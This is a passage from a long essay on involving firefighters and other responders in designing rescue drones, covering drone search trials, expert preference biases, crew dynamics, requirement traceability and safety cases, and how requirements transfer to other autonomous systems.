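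In *Drone Efficacy Study*, Eyerman, Crispino and colleagues (2018) did this in the mountains of Ireland and Wales. The study was a joint project of the drone manufacturer DJI, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and the research firm Black Channel. Experienced rescuers searched on foot in teams of four, with or without a drone. They had an hour to find a yellow and black rescue suit that the researchers had left where a hiker might have fallen, such as at the bottom of a cliff.

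| | With a drone | Without a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 8 | 5 |
| Searches | 30 | 20 |
| Targets found | 23 (77%) | 17 (85%) |
| Average time when found | 1,150 seconds | 1,268 seconds |
| Average if each failed search counts as 60 minutes | 1,722 seconds | 1,618 seconds |

In 19 matched pairs of searches, the drone teams were 191 seconds faster on average. Eyerman and colleagues write in the report that the times varied too much for them to generalise, but EENA's press release carried the headline *Drones help search and rescue teams find victims faster, new study shows*.

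The headline result also excludes failed searches. The last row of the table counts each of those as taking the full hour, which understates the time because a real search would have continued. The drone teams were slower on that measure. Neither result is conclusive. The difference in success rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 15-point advantage for the drone teams to a 29-point advantage for the others.

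EENA's *Drone Efficacy Study Project* attributes the drone teams' lower success rate to a lack of standard procedures and specialised training. The debriefings make this plausible, since drone teams reported many false sightings, some ran out of batteries, and some operators didn't know all their camera settings. But participants also complained that the suit was hard to see from the air in bright sun, which would be a fault of the trial rather than the teams. They also pointed out that a drone can show where the victim is not, which helps a real incident commander but didn't count in a trial that timed only the discovery.

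Researchers would need a much larger trial to settle the matter. If the true success rates were 77% and 85%, they would need about 375 independent searches in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 50 searches in this study also weren't independent, because 13 teams carried them out and some people searched on two days.

A crossover design, in which each team searches both with and without the drone, reduces the number of participants needed because each team serves as its own comparison. Physician's Weekly describes one such randomised trial, with 24 missions by six teams. The trial measured both the time until rescuers saw the patient and the time until they began treatment. Time to treatment is closer to what matters for survival.

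These trials test drones, not the methods used to design them. To test participatory design, researchers would need to pay for several design projects that involve responders and several that don't. If a trial gave teams the same drones with one of two control screens, one developed with responders and one without, even 750 searches would show only which screen was better, because the trial would include just one project of each kind.

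## Where expert judgement misleads and participation fails

A team can't assume that following its experts' advice makes a system safer until researchers compare design projects that involve responders with projects that don't. Experts sometimes prefer designs that slow them down, or judge a new machine by the way they work today. They may also keep good advice to themselves because an officer is in the room, or give it to developers who ignore it. A team can often spot these problems if it knows what to look for, but fixing them takes money and time, and much of that time has to come from the responders.

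### Preferring the worse design

People are often wrong about which of two designs they work better with, as Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 1995 in *When users want what's not best for them*. According to Ziv, Lidor and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Performance Dissociation in Golf Putting*, Andre and Wickens's explanation was that people know little about the mental processes that determine how quickly and accurately they use a machine. A firefighter notices that a control feels familiar, but probably doesn't notice that each alert takes half a second longer to read.

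Professional training doesn't stop people from preferring designs that make them perform worse. In one experiment that Ziv and colleagues describe, 20 professional ergonomists tried and rated five computer menus. The menu with the best speed and accuracy got the lowest ratings, and the menu with the worst results was often the favourite. Only four people tried each menu, so this is weak evidence by itself. But postgraduate meteorology students also chose weather maps cluttered with irrelevant detail about a third of the time, and they did worse as a result.

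Chen, Giannoli and Floreano (2026), in *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View*, found that people's preferences between two ways of controlling drones did not match their performance. Fourteen people steered a simulated swarm of 15 drones through obstacle courses, once with an ordinary hand-held transmitter and once by leaning, turning their heads and moving their hands. Thirteen were faster with body control, and the average time fell by 19.4%, but the participants were divided about which method they preferred.

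Those who preferred the transmitter may have had a good reason. All 14 people found body control more physically demanding, and runs averaged less than two minutes, while a river search can last for hours. The researchers found no difference in crashes. They adjusted the body controls to each participant and smoothed the commands but did neither for the transmitter, so the gain in speed may not come from body movement itself. The participants were volunteers from a university community with an average age of 22, and a rescue pilot with years of practice on a transmitter might have done better with it.

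Experience can also shape what people want. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), a study of a partly automated wheelchair, 15 participants preferred to share control with the machine, six preferred to steer by themselves and nobody preferred full automation. Those who had used a joystick or wheelchair before were more likely to want manual control. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* reports consistently better performance when software helped guide the arm, but only six of the 12 users preferred that mode. Five preferred the joystick, and one liked both. Some users wanted to beat the automation, while others found it unreliable.

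A drone pilot may have mixed motives for resisting automation. Distrust of unreliable software is useful information for a design team, and so is a wish to keep flying skills in practice, since someone has to take over when the software fails. But wanting to beat the machine is a poor reason to give a commander more work during a rescue.

Satisfaction scores can also fail to reflect a safety benefit. In *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control* (2024), drivers had significantly fewer accidents in an emergency swerve when the car helped to steer, but on average they were no more satisfied than when steering alone. Some called the sudden intervention unpleasant or annoying, but still desirable.

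A team can check for this problem by asking people to rank the designs before anyone looks at the results, then comparing the ranking with the logs. If the favourite design leads to more missed victims, the team should ask what people like about it. An answer about a particular moment in a mission deserves more weight than one about how the screen looks.

This requires two working versions, at least twice as much testing time, and a comparison of results between the designs. The Swedish heatmap study did not make that comparison for awareness. The logs also cover only what the team chose to measure, and a two-minute test would never show that a pilot's back hurts after an hour.

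Offering both designs and letting each commander choose can make performance worse. Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2026), in *To Swarm or Not to Swarm*, tested this in a simulated search at sea with 20 drones. Participants either set routes for individual drones, assigned areas to the whole swarm, or had both options. Assigning areas gave the best overall results. With both options, participants had the extra job of managing two kinds of control and did worse at detecting objects than when they could only assign areas.

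### Judging a future system by present practice

Experts know the work as it is now, but a new machine may change it. Human-factors researchers call this the envisioned world problem, a name associated with Woods and Dekker's *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000). Experts have to judge a way of working that doesn't exist yet, so they fill the gaps with what they know. A commander who is used to one drone and one pilot may assume that there will always be a pilot to ask what the drone is doing, but with six autonomous drones there may not be one.

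According to Hollnagel's (2023) slides, envisioned worlds are hard to discuss because there are always several versions of what a change will do, and each is vague about the details of future work. Two firefighters can therefore both approve of "a drone that finds victims" while imagining different drones.

Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), developed a remedy while studying proposals to let aircraft choose their own routes, with air traffic controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so the researchers taught working controllers, pilots and flight dispatchers its rules and gave them "future incidents" to resolve together. Each incident was built around a problem that could happen in any air traffic system, such as a radio failure, a thunderstorm or a loss of cabin pressure.

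In the exercises, controllers had to choose between stepping in early, with little evidence to justify it and a lot of extra work, and waiting, which meant taking over in the middle of a situation that might be getting worse. A computer alarm didn't solve this, because designers have to set its threshold in advance and the alarm typically goes off too early or too late.

A commander of several autonomous drones faces much the same choice. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, where something goes wrong, from an exception, where the others involved may not be handling a problem well. A low battery on a drone tracking a victim is an anomaly, but the commander doesn't need to intervene if a replacement is already on its way. An ordinary battery alarm doesn't show whether one is coming, and firefighters who have only worked with human pilots might not think to ask for that information, because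 the pilot would have told them.

A team should suspect the problem when every suggestion improves a tool the experts already have. The team can also ask each expert to write down who will be doing what three minutes into a mission. If the answers describe different systems, the experts haven't been discussing the same design.

To use future incidents, someone has to write the rules of a system that nobody has built, teach those rules to the experts and invent believable problems. The experts then react only to problems that someone thought of, under rules that may change. Waiting for a finished system would give better evidence, but Dekker and Woods decided against it because the later a team learns something, the less it can change.

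Computer models can help a team choose which incidents to write. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) represent a mission as a network of tasks and the information or equipment each task needs. Running the model shows when the work of coordinating people and robots would build up. For a river search, it might show that a battery change, a new sighting and the boat launch all need the commander at once. The team could then rehearse that moment with firefighters. IJtsma and Hargis don't intend the model for validation, and it can't include a task that its builders don't know about.

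### When experts misunderstand the AI

An excellent rescuer can still misunderstand a question about software. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of misunderstanding in a less dangerous field. For 12 weeks, one of the researchers joined a three-person university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The domain experts were mainly the university's teaching consultants.

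The developers wanted a second language model to mark the chatbot's answers, and they asked experts to improve the marking criteria in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. The experts often lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. One recalled, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". The experts noticed marks they disagreed with, but they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the new marks, so their edits remained minor.

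This was one team at one university, and nobody tested whether experts who understood the marking would have written better criteria. But the same confusion could easily arise with drones. If a developer asks firefighters how confident the software should be before it raises an alert, they may take 80% confidence to mean that the drone is right four times out of five, which isn't necessarily true. It would be better to ask about consequences, such as whether they would accept 30 more false alarms an hour to find one more victim in 20. The engineers would have to work out the real figures from recorded footage.

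Asking people to predict what software will do is a good test of whether they understand it. For example, a team can show firefighters ten new river images and ask which ones the software will flag. If the firefighters do no better than chance, they aren't ready to decide how far a commander should trust the software.

The consultants understood the automatic marking better once they saw sample marks with explanations. They also asked for the criteria in advance and for a way to test changes during the session. A drone team could provide a slider that changes the alert threshold on recorded video, so firefighters can see how each setting affects the number of false alarms and missed victims. Building the slider takes programming time, and what firefighters learn from it goes out of date when the software changes.

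The developers who teach the experts also choose which weaknesses to mention. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's success on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX. The airliner's version had important differences, but Boeing didn't tell the pilots about them, so the pilots couldn't object. An independent engineer could check what a drone company teaches responders, but this would require another salary and access to the company's test results.

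### Silence within a crew

Firefighters may be reluctant to contradict their captain in a design session because they still have to work for the captain afterwards. Politeness towards the visiting design team adds to the pressure to agree, especially if the team has travelled a long way and is visibly proud of its prototype.

The evidence on silence comes mostly from accidents and bears only indirectly on design sessions. Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the conditions that precede disasters. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail, but the organisation didn't act on that knowledge. The case shows how much can go wrong when people who know about a fault can't get others to act on it, though it doesn't show that a captain's presence would stop a firefighter from criticising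 an alarm.

To find out whether people are holding back, a team can collect brief private notes before the discussion and compare them with what people say aloud. If six of eight firefighters write that an alert is confusing but only one says so aloud, the team has found a problem with the session as well as with the alert. Another warning sign is conversation stopping whenever the senior officer gives an opinion.

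The simplest remedy is for junior members to speak first. Separate meetings are safer for them, but take more time and lose useful exchanges in which the captain might explain why an awkward rule exists. Anonymous notes offer little protection in a boat crew of four, because everyone can guess who wrote them.

Teams can also invite people known to disagree. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to accept and reward habitual critics. In the chatbot project, one consultant was glad to be included as "an AI skeptic". A sceptic who objects to everything will slow the work, and one invited for show may have no effect.

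### Participation without power

Critics use the term pseudo-participation for projects that invite users to take part but leave every important decision to the developers. The users' attendance makes the design look more legitimate than it is. Kroll and colleagues describe a related danger in safety work, where organisations carry out risk-management activities for their own sake without reducing any risk. For example, a drone company could hold a workshop with firefighters that does nothing to make its drones safer, then cite it in sales presentations.

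Users can also lose influence without anyone intending it. In the chatbot project, 18 experts contributed more than 130 conversations by advising a simulated lecturer. The developers judged this too little to train on, so they used the conversations as models for 1,000 synthetic ones. They were short of time and didn't check these directly before training. Later they asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the job proved tedious, so the developers did it themselves, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how experts would judge. Each decision saved time but left the experts with less say over a system that depended on their knowledge.

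Defenders of limited consultation can reply that finding a hazard is useful no matter who makes the decisions. If a firefighter points out that rescuers on the bank will cause false alarms, an engineer can fix the problem without giving the firefighter a say in design decisions. Consultation is also cheaper than shared decision-making, and a fire chief may not want responsibility for the design.

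Consulting experts can reveal hazards, but somebody still has to fix them, and few rescue drones have a regulator that presses for fixes as the FDA does with medical devices. Responders who see their warnings ignored will probably stop giving them. A company that only wants advice should call the process consultation and promise a written answer to every hazard people report.

A project's records should show whether users have real influence. Good evidence would be a feature that the developers wanted but the responders rejected, or a launch that the company postponed because a crew wasn't satisfied. Counting accepted suggestions is misleading, because a company can accept twenty colour changes and refuse the one change that limits what the drone may do on its own. Changes that the developer had reason to resist are more informative.

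A right to stop deployment, which South Bend's review board may or may not have, is stronger still. The contract should name who can use it, what evidence would lift the stop, and who pays for the delay. If nobody ever uses the right, outsiders can't easily tell whether the system was good or the right had no force in practice. The right also has drawbacks, since a company facing possible delays will charge more, and a department that could have stopped a drone may share the blame when it crashes.

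Design teams can easily stop inviting individual firefighters who object too much, but a union or professional body is harder to exclude. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has argued that it needs to influence research on AI in its field, and its working group had met more than 36 times by early 2024. The number of meetings doesn't show how much influence it has had, but the federation can keep pressing a point after any one controller has gone back to work.

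### Who decides when people disagree

Experts who disagree may be describing different jobs. A boat crew wants a drone low over the victim as a marker, while the commander wants it high enough to see the whole river bend. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, users and senior managers also sometimes have directly opposed goals. A chief might want one person to supervise all the drones because the department is short of staff, while that person wants a second operator.

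A vote is a poor way to settle disputes about hazards. If only one of ten firefighters has seen a drone lose its position under a steel bridge, the team should still investigate what that firefighter saw. Majority opinion is more useful for questions such as where to put a button.

Disputes are harder to settle when an expert's judgement conflicts with a safety principle. The case for giving engineers a veto is that they can know about failures too rare for any one crew to have seen, can calculate how a battery or radio link will perform, and may have to answer for the result. A firefighter's confidence in a design can't replace that knowledge and accountability, particularly because people can prefer the design that makes them slower.

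The case for giving users a veto is that they have to act on what the machine reports, in conditions the engineers may never have experienced. Engineers may also apply a general safety principle to work it doesn't fit. For example, the rule that a drone must fly home on a low battery seemed sensible until someone described a case where the drone would leave a sailor alone at sea. If engineers impose a design that crews distrust, the crews may work around it or not use it at all.

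Both arguments are good, but they apply to different questions. The following division is a proposal, not a research finding.

| Disagreement | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Whether something works as claimed | A test | Both sides agree beforehand what result would settle it. |
| Whether a design breaks a technical safety limit | The engineer may refuse it | The engineer records the hazard and the evidence, and an outside reviewer hears appeals. |
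| Whether a crew can use the system on a real call | The responders may refuse it | They describe the situation in which it would fail. |
| Whose safety comes first when a design protects one person and endangers another | The official accountable to the public | The official hears from those at risk and publishes the reasons. |

Under these rules, the South Bend dispute over the full-screen view would have led to a test of whether commanders who use it miss more alarms from other drones.

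The two vetoes let either side block a risky design but not force one on the other, so disputes can end in stalemate. A department that keeps searching without drones still takes a risk, because a drone might have found someone the boat crew missed. The two sides should set a deadline for each dispute and agree on what happens if they miss it, such as a trial of a limited version under close supervision.

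### The burden on emergency services

Participatory design takes time from people who have other work to do. If eight firefighters attend six three-hour sessions, the department gives up 144 hours, not counting travel and preparation. When they attend on duty, it may also have to pay colleagues to cover for them. Volunteer firefighters give up time with their families or at their regular jobs.

Repetition, like long hours, can strain experts. The chatbot team paid its experts by the hour and let them work at their own pace, but one could get through only two or three simulated conversations before they became repetitive. That expert suggested speaking instead of typing, which would also suit firefighters who would rather describe a rescue than fill in a form. Developers should save experts for questions that only experts can answer, and check spelling, menus and buttons themselves.

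Some contributions are painful to make. Another article in Communications of the ACM gives an illustrative story of designers who follow good practice in a woman's home, while she grows more upset at having to talk about her loss. A firefighter going back over a failed rescue, or a relative of someone who drowned, could be in the same position. They should be able to choose what to discuss and stop at any time, even if the team never hears about the incident that interested it most.

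Experts may also worry about how their knowledge will be used. One teaching consultant said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts, before they agree to take part, whether developers will use their contributions for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that limit later uses, and recognition beyond hourly pay, such as authorship or shared rights. These terms take time to negotiate and may put off a company that wants to sell the system elsewhere.

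Paying for replacement staff would help most departments, but the money shouldn't come directly from a company whose product the department can stop. A public research grant or a state emergency agency would be a better source. Without such support, mainly large departments will be able to take part, and a small volunteer crew may end up with a system that needs a second operator it doesn't have.

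## Turning findings into requirements and carrying them to other systems

A department that gives 144 hours of its firefighters' time should be able to find out whether and how developers used their remarks. Small departments that can't spare those hours would also benefit if developers could reuse what they learned from other crews. Tracing remarks and reusing them both require records of who made each remark, what problem it exposed and what circumstances made it a problem.

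### From "where is home?" to a safety case

The South Bend firefighter who asked "where is home?" about a returning drone also proposed an icon to mark the place on the map. A note-taker should record the question and the proposal separately, because the question is evidence of a problem and the icon is only one way to solve it. A line showing the drone's route home might work better.

The note should also give the date, the speaker's role, the prototype version and what the drone was doing. Agrawal and colleagues linked the question to the requisite memory trap, because the firefighter would have had to remember something the screen could have shown. If the note-taker writes only "add home icon", a developer tidying the map two years later may delete the icon without realising that anyone needed it.

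To find the failure mode, the team asks what could have happened if nobody had answered the question. The commander might have mistaken the return for a malfunction and taken over a drone that was working correctly. Or bystanders might have been standing where the drone was about to land, and nobody would have known they had to move.

The table follows the danger to bystanders through the remaining steps. The firefighter's question is real, but the other entries are illustrations, not taken from DroneResponse's records.

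| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Note | "Where is home?" A firefighter asked this when a simulated drone with a low battery turned back by itself. |
| Failure mode | The commander doesn't know where a returning drone will land, so nobody moves people out of the way. |
| Requirement | Within one second of a drone starting to return, the map must show its landing place, labelled with the drone's number. If the place is outside the visible map, an arrow must show its direction and distance. |
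| Software test | A simulator triggers 1,000 returns and compares the place on the map with the place where each drone lands. |
| Test with people | The facilitator freezes the mission just after a drone turns back, and the commander marks its landing place on a blank map. |
| Safety case | Claim: the commander knows where each returning drone will land in time to have the place cleared. Evidence: the results of both tests. Assumption: someone is free to clear it. |

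"Make home clear" would be too vague to test. One second is only a starting value, and the test with people may show that it should be shorter or could be longer.

The software test checks that the map is correct, and the test with people checks that a commander can use it, since a correctly placed symbol can still be hard to find among twenty others. The software test also has to include drones that take off from a boat but have their home on the bank. If a programmer mistakenly draws the launch point instead of the home point, tests where the two are the same won't reveal the error.

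A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. To build one, the team starts with a broad claim, such as "returning drones don't injure people", and divides it into smaller claims until it can support each one with evidence. The claim about returning drones also depends on the drone having enough power to reach its landing place and on people there having time to move. The map tests support neither condition, so the team can't cite the new icon as proof that returns are safe.

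Chambers and colleagues say that a risky field test in HIFuzz, their method for testing pilots' mistakes, may need its own safety case. They want the safety case to include guidance on how participants can carry out the test safely. Teams can choose their own method of hazard analysis, as long as it covers the hazards of every test.

### Keeping track of where requirements came from

Traceability means being able to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to the software, tests and safety claims that depend on it. In *Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2023) explain that safety cases easily go out of date because developers keep changing the system while the safety analysis is a separate process. The analysts who review the safety case also often lack knowledge of the work the system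 supports. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang propose linking parts of the system to the safety analysis, displaying what has changed, and asking for the reason for each change. Their example of emergency drones shows that this is workable, but not how many errors it would prevent.

If a developer changes the software so that a drone's home position moves with the boat, an analyst can follow the links to see that the landing-place requirement, both of its tests and a safety claim depend on that position. The analyst can then see that commanders were tested only with a fixed symbol and ask for a new test with a moving one. Without the links, the old results could stay in the safety case even though they came from the earlier design.

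Links back to the source also stop a team from crediting firefighters with ideas that weren't theirs. In South Bend, the researchers had already planned the warning about lost contact, and the firefighters approved its blinking timer after an explanation and discussion. Agrawal and colleagues also propose that the system should explain a drone's actions after a mission, but acknowledge that they didn't directly discuss this with the firefighters. Both ideas may be good, but a later team should be able to see what part the firefighters played in each.

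Teams should also record the suggestions they reject. When analysing their notes, the South Bend researchers separated the requirements they had accepted as valid and feasible from those they had rejected. A team that reuses their approach should add why each suggestion was rejected, who decided and what would justify reopening the decision. It should also tell the person who made the suggestion about the decision.

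An example from South Bend shows why the reason behind a suggestion matters. Many firefighters have been injured when a roof collapsed because of an undetected fire inside. In brainstorming sessions about building fires, which Agrawal and colleagues describe in their paper on requirements, firefighters suggested that drones could mark hotspots on the roof with lasers. If a team rejected this idea because a laser could dazzle someone, firefighters would still need to know where the roof is dangerous, and a thermal map on a tablet might show them. If the team recorded only that it had rejected lasers, it might forget that need.

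Grouping remarks by subject can reveal a need that several people expressed in different ways. The South Bend researchers sorted the contributions from their design sessions into ten themes, including alerts, autonomy, and teams and roles. If a team has rejected four different suggestions for warning crews about weak roofs, the hazard remains unaddressed.

All this takes time, and not every button colour needs a full record. A reasonable compromise is to trace everything connected to a hazard and keep brief notes on the rest.

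### A procedure for transfer

A requirement can be right for one system and harmful in another, even if the wording fits both. Before reusing one, a team can go through four steps:

1. State the mechanism, meaning why the original problem occurred and how the remedy was supposed to help.
2. List the conditions that the mechanism and the remedy depend on, especially the tempo of the work, the structure of the team, the cost of delay and the means of control.
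3. Compare those conditions in the new system, with help from people who do that work.
4. Retest whatever differs.

Nobody has measured whether teams that follow these proposed steps make fewer mistakes, but the steps do require a team to explain why it expects a finding to hold elsewhere.

One requirement is to show how long contact has been lost. The South Bend version applies to people as well as drones, and the warning must also give the last known position. This matters because a map can keep showing a drone at its last known position after the radio link fails, with no sign that the symbol is out of date. A drone flying at 10 metres per second could be 110 metres from that position after 11 seconds without contact.

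People can have outdated information even when the link works. Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment* that people often act on stale data, because data takes time to arrive and appear on the screen, and people then take time to understand it and decide what to do.

The same mechanism affects driverless taxis, whose remote assistants see the road through the car's cameras. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when the real light had already turned red. The operator still had contact with the car but the video was delayed, so a requirement that covered only lost contact would not have covered this case.

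| Condition | River-search drones | Driverless taxis | What to change or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | A few seconds of silence can put a drone well away from its symbol. | A car at 50 km/h moves 14 metres in a second, and a light can change in less. | Measure the age of the picture in fractions of a second. |
| Team structure | The commander may be able to see the drone or radio someone on the bank. | The assistant may be in another country, with nobody at the scene to ask. | Test assistants with only the information they would have at work. |
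| Cost of delay | The search may lose sight of a victim. | Waiting may block a junction, but moving too soon may cause a crash. | Count needless waiting as well as dangerous instructions. |
| Means of control | The commander can send another drone to look. | The assistant gives instructions to a car that also has its own sensors. | Have the car check each instruction against what its sensors detect now. |

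Copying the blinking timer would be a mistake. A timer that counted whole seconds would miss short delays that matter at a junction, but one that blinked at every short delay might blink so often on a patchy mobile network that the assistants would learn to ignore it.

A better requirement would have the system attach the time of the picture to each instruction, and have the car reject the instruction if the light had changed since then. The assistant should still see a warning when the picture is seriously late, but no one can be expected to correct for a half-second delay in their head. The purpose is still to prevent people's outdated information from causing harm, but the car would now do much of what the screen was meant to do.

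Researchers could retest it by showing remote assistants recorded junctions with delays of 0.2, one and three seconds, with and without the warning. They would count dangerous instructions and unnecessary refusals. They shouldn't explain the warning beforehand unless real assistants would get the same explanation.

The requirement would need a different change for an underwater vehicle that surfaces every six hours to report its position. Four hours of silence would be normal, so an operator would need to know how overdue the vehicle was rather than how long it had been silent.

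### A finding to leave behind

The full-screen view that South Bend's firefighters wanted for a possible victim should not be carried over to drones that guard a power plant. It makes sense in a rescue because a life may depend on one sighting, the mission is short and a second operator watches the other drones. Guard drones may fly for weeks, and false alarms are routine. If one guard supervises them all, a full-screen picture at every alert would repeatedly hide the rest of the site.

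Merritt and colleagues, who have worked with emergency services and power plant security staff, note that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term but narrow people's attention. For the power plant, a small picture that the guard can enlarge would be a safer starting point. Nobody has tested this against the full-screen view or measured whether the full-screen view helped in South Bend.

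The questions behind a requirement often transfer to other systems better than the requirement itself. Agrawal and colleagues wrote 17 questions for working out how people and drones should interact, drawing on river rescue and four other missions, including defibrillator delivery and water sampling. One is which decisions a drone should make alone under normal conditions. Another is when a person, rather than a fixed rule, should decide to raise or lower the drone's autonomy.

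They then applied the questions to a building fire. In the resulting scenario, drones are mapping the building when firefighters notice smoke at another part of it. The firefighters add the smoke to the information that the drones share, rather than ordering a drone to move. The drones then change their plan, and one looks for victims through the windows with a thermal camera. People in the river search similarly needed to pass on what they could see, but the information and the drones' response were different.

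This is modest evidence, because the researchers answered the questions themselves, using notes from earlier brainstorming with firefighters from the same department. It shows that a team can use the questions to organise what it already knows about a new mission. A live session with a different fire department would be a better test of whether the questions uncover anything new.

### The MITRE guide

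Teams can also start from a general list of requirements. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) derived one from research on how people work with automation and published it in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, which they wrote for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. The requirements fall into ten themes, such as predictability, calibrated trust (knowing when and how far to rely on a machine) and directability (being able to redirect it).

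A team can adapt the list from the top down, by making the general requirements specific to its own system. For example, one general requirement is that operators can redirect an automated system's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, this became the requirements that the operator must be able to change the scan pattern and must be able to intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

A team can also work from the bottom up, starting with what experts have told it. Army planners said they wanted to check facts before the system generated orders. McDermott and colleagues turned this into a user story, a short statement of who wants what and often why. In their story, a planner wants access to the information behind each order. Similarly, the question "Where is home?" could become "As a drone commander, I want to see where each drone will land so that I can have the place cleared." A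 user story preserves the reason, but a tester still needs the more precise requirement.

The guide recommends interviewing at least three to five experts in each role, for about 90 minutes each. This many interviews is enough to avoid relying on one person's habits, but not to show that a finished system is safe. McDermott and colleagues also warn that the general requirements may contradict each other, because no single system is supposed to meet them all. Developers are therefore not meant to copy the whole list into a contract.

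The guide also includes an interview for evaluating existing systems. McDermott and colleagues first tried it as a written questionnaire on a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles, but the answers became shorter and less useful as people went on. The evaluation still found that a vehicle with a failed sensor would carry on until its operator noticed. After adapting a requirement, a drone team could use the same interview to look for problems that its tests don't cover.

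Themes can be easier to transfer than finished requirements. For rescue drones, Cleland-Huang and colleagues started with eight of MITRE's ten themes and extended them to include mutual awareness. A commander should know what a drone is doing, and the drone should have some information about how busy the commander is before it asks for help. The researchers have tried several of the resulting models in simulation or with physical drones.

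### What a catalogue of requirements can show

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) built a larger catalogue. They started with 72 candidate documents and kept 14, including aviation and robot safety standards, the MITRE guide and the South Bend design paper. They extracted 361 requirements for teamwork between people and robots from these documents and sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories. The requirement to show a drone's landing place would probably go under "system status visibility", which covers what a robot is doing and will do next.

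To check whether the categories suited other material, the researchers collected 448 more requirements from 19 new sources in six fields, from aviation to social robots. Of these, 412 (92%) fitted one of the subcategories, and the other 36 fitted a main category but none of its subcategories. The researchers also interviewed five specialists, who found the scheme coherent and practical.

The 92% shows that the categories are broad enough for a wide range of requirements, but not that any of those requirements would be valid in another system. Requirements are classified by subject, so "a drone must fly home when its battery is low" and "a drone must stay with the victim when its battery is low" could go into the same subcategory, even though following the wrong one might kill someone. Whether a requirement is valid depends on what happens when people use the system.

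A catalogue can make weak evidence look as strong as good evidence. An observation from three design sessions in South Bend and a rule from an established standard each count as one requirement. Anyone who takes a requirement from the catalogue should check whether its source was an accident, an experiment or somebody's opinion.

The catalogue is better for finding gaps. A drone team could sort its own requirements into the 21 subcategories and see which are empty. If it had nothing on restarting after an emergency stop, it could ask firefighters who should be allowed to put a drone back in the air and what that person would need to check first.

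Only 8 of the 448 new requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected concerned recovering from a failure, restarting, overriding or shutting down a robot, or warning that a decision aid can't help. They conclude that specifications neglect what happens at failure, restart and handover. The same four subcategories made up 8% of their original collection (29 of 361 requirements), compared with 2% of the new one. The new collection came largely from research papers, whose writers may have had little reason to list every way of stopping a robot. A company's private specification could look quite different.

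Comparisons between fields also need care. Only 3 of the 61 requirements from emergency response (about 5%) concerned communication and decision support, compared with 42% of those from health care. But the 61 came from only four sources, and the firefighters in South Bend spent much of their time on alarms, colours and buttons, which belong in this category. The count therefore doesn't show that fire crews need less help with decisions than nurses do.

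### Reusing a test instead of a requirement

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken another approach by standardising tests. For about two decades it has worked with search-and-rescue teams and bomb squads on test methods for response robots, and many of these methods have become ASTM International standards. Responders describe what a robot has to do, and engineers turn this into small tasks that other people can repeat with simple equipment. A ground robot may have to cross a bed of uneven wooden blocks, climb stairs or read an eye chart through its camera. A drone pilot may have to fly around a stand of buckets pointing in different directions and line up the camera to see the target inside each one.

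Tests like these let responders in one place benefit from the experience of those elsewhere without adopting the same priorities. A mountain rescue team and a city fire department can use the same bucket test but require different scores. A department can also use the test to compare pilots or to see whether training has helped.

Simple tests are easy to repeat, but their simplicity limits what they cover. A drone and pilot who score well on the bucket tests may still raise an alarm while the commander is listening to two radios. The tests work well for ruling out equipment that can't do the basic tasks, but a department would still need an exercise to see whether the remaining equipment suits its crew.

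### Three attempts at transfer

Recent projects have tried to transfer software, design methods and accident lessons from one setting to another. They are more useful for showing what to compare than for proving that a particular finding transfers.

Merritt and colleagues use the same software design for NAMUR, their rescue and firefighting project, and PERSIST, a second Danish project on drones that monitor, inspect and guard critical infrastructure over days and many shifts. In both, five agents built on large language models divide the work. One interprets the operator's request, and the others handle schedules, locations, drone movements and summaries. Conventional software tools do the calculations, and they vary with the job. Rescue drones have a tool for planning how to cover a search area, while drones at a power plant have one for planning photographs that show how much biomass is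 in store.

The operator must preview and approve the drones' movements in this design, but approval may work differently in a rescue than at a power plant. During a rescue, an operator is at the screen, and approval mainly adds a few seconds' delay. At a power plant, someone might schedule a biomass estimate for 2 pm every weekday. If the operator approves the whole schedule once, a crane could later arrive in the flight path without anyone noticing, but an operator who has to approve each flight may eventually do so mostly out of habit.

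Merritt and colleagues recognise part of this difference. They want immediate confirmation in emergencies. At infrastructure sites, where a new shift has to understand what the drones did overnight, they want summaries and later accountability. They have demonstrated the software with live ground vehicles and drones. But the projects run in parallel, and the paper contains no experiment on whether a requirement from one project holds in the other.

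In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) compared settings from the beginning. Twenty-two participants, including health workers, programmers and artists, met for three hours a week over 14 weeks to design robots for an emergency department, a rehabilitation facility and a sleep clinic. The robots were meant to relieve staff of tasks that keep them away from patients, such as paperwork and unnecessary walking. Teams worked on different settings and progressed from storyboards to cardboard models to full-scale prototypes. Robotics lessons during the project helped people without a technical background take part.

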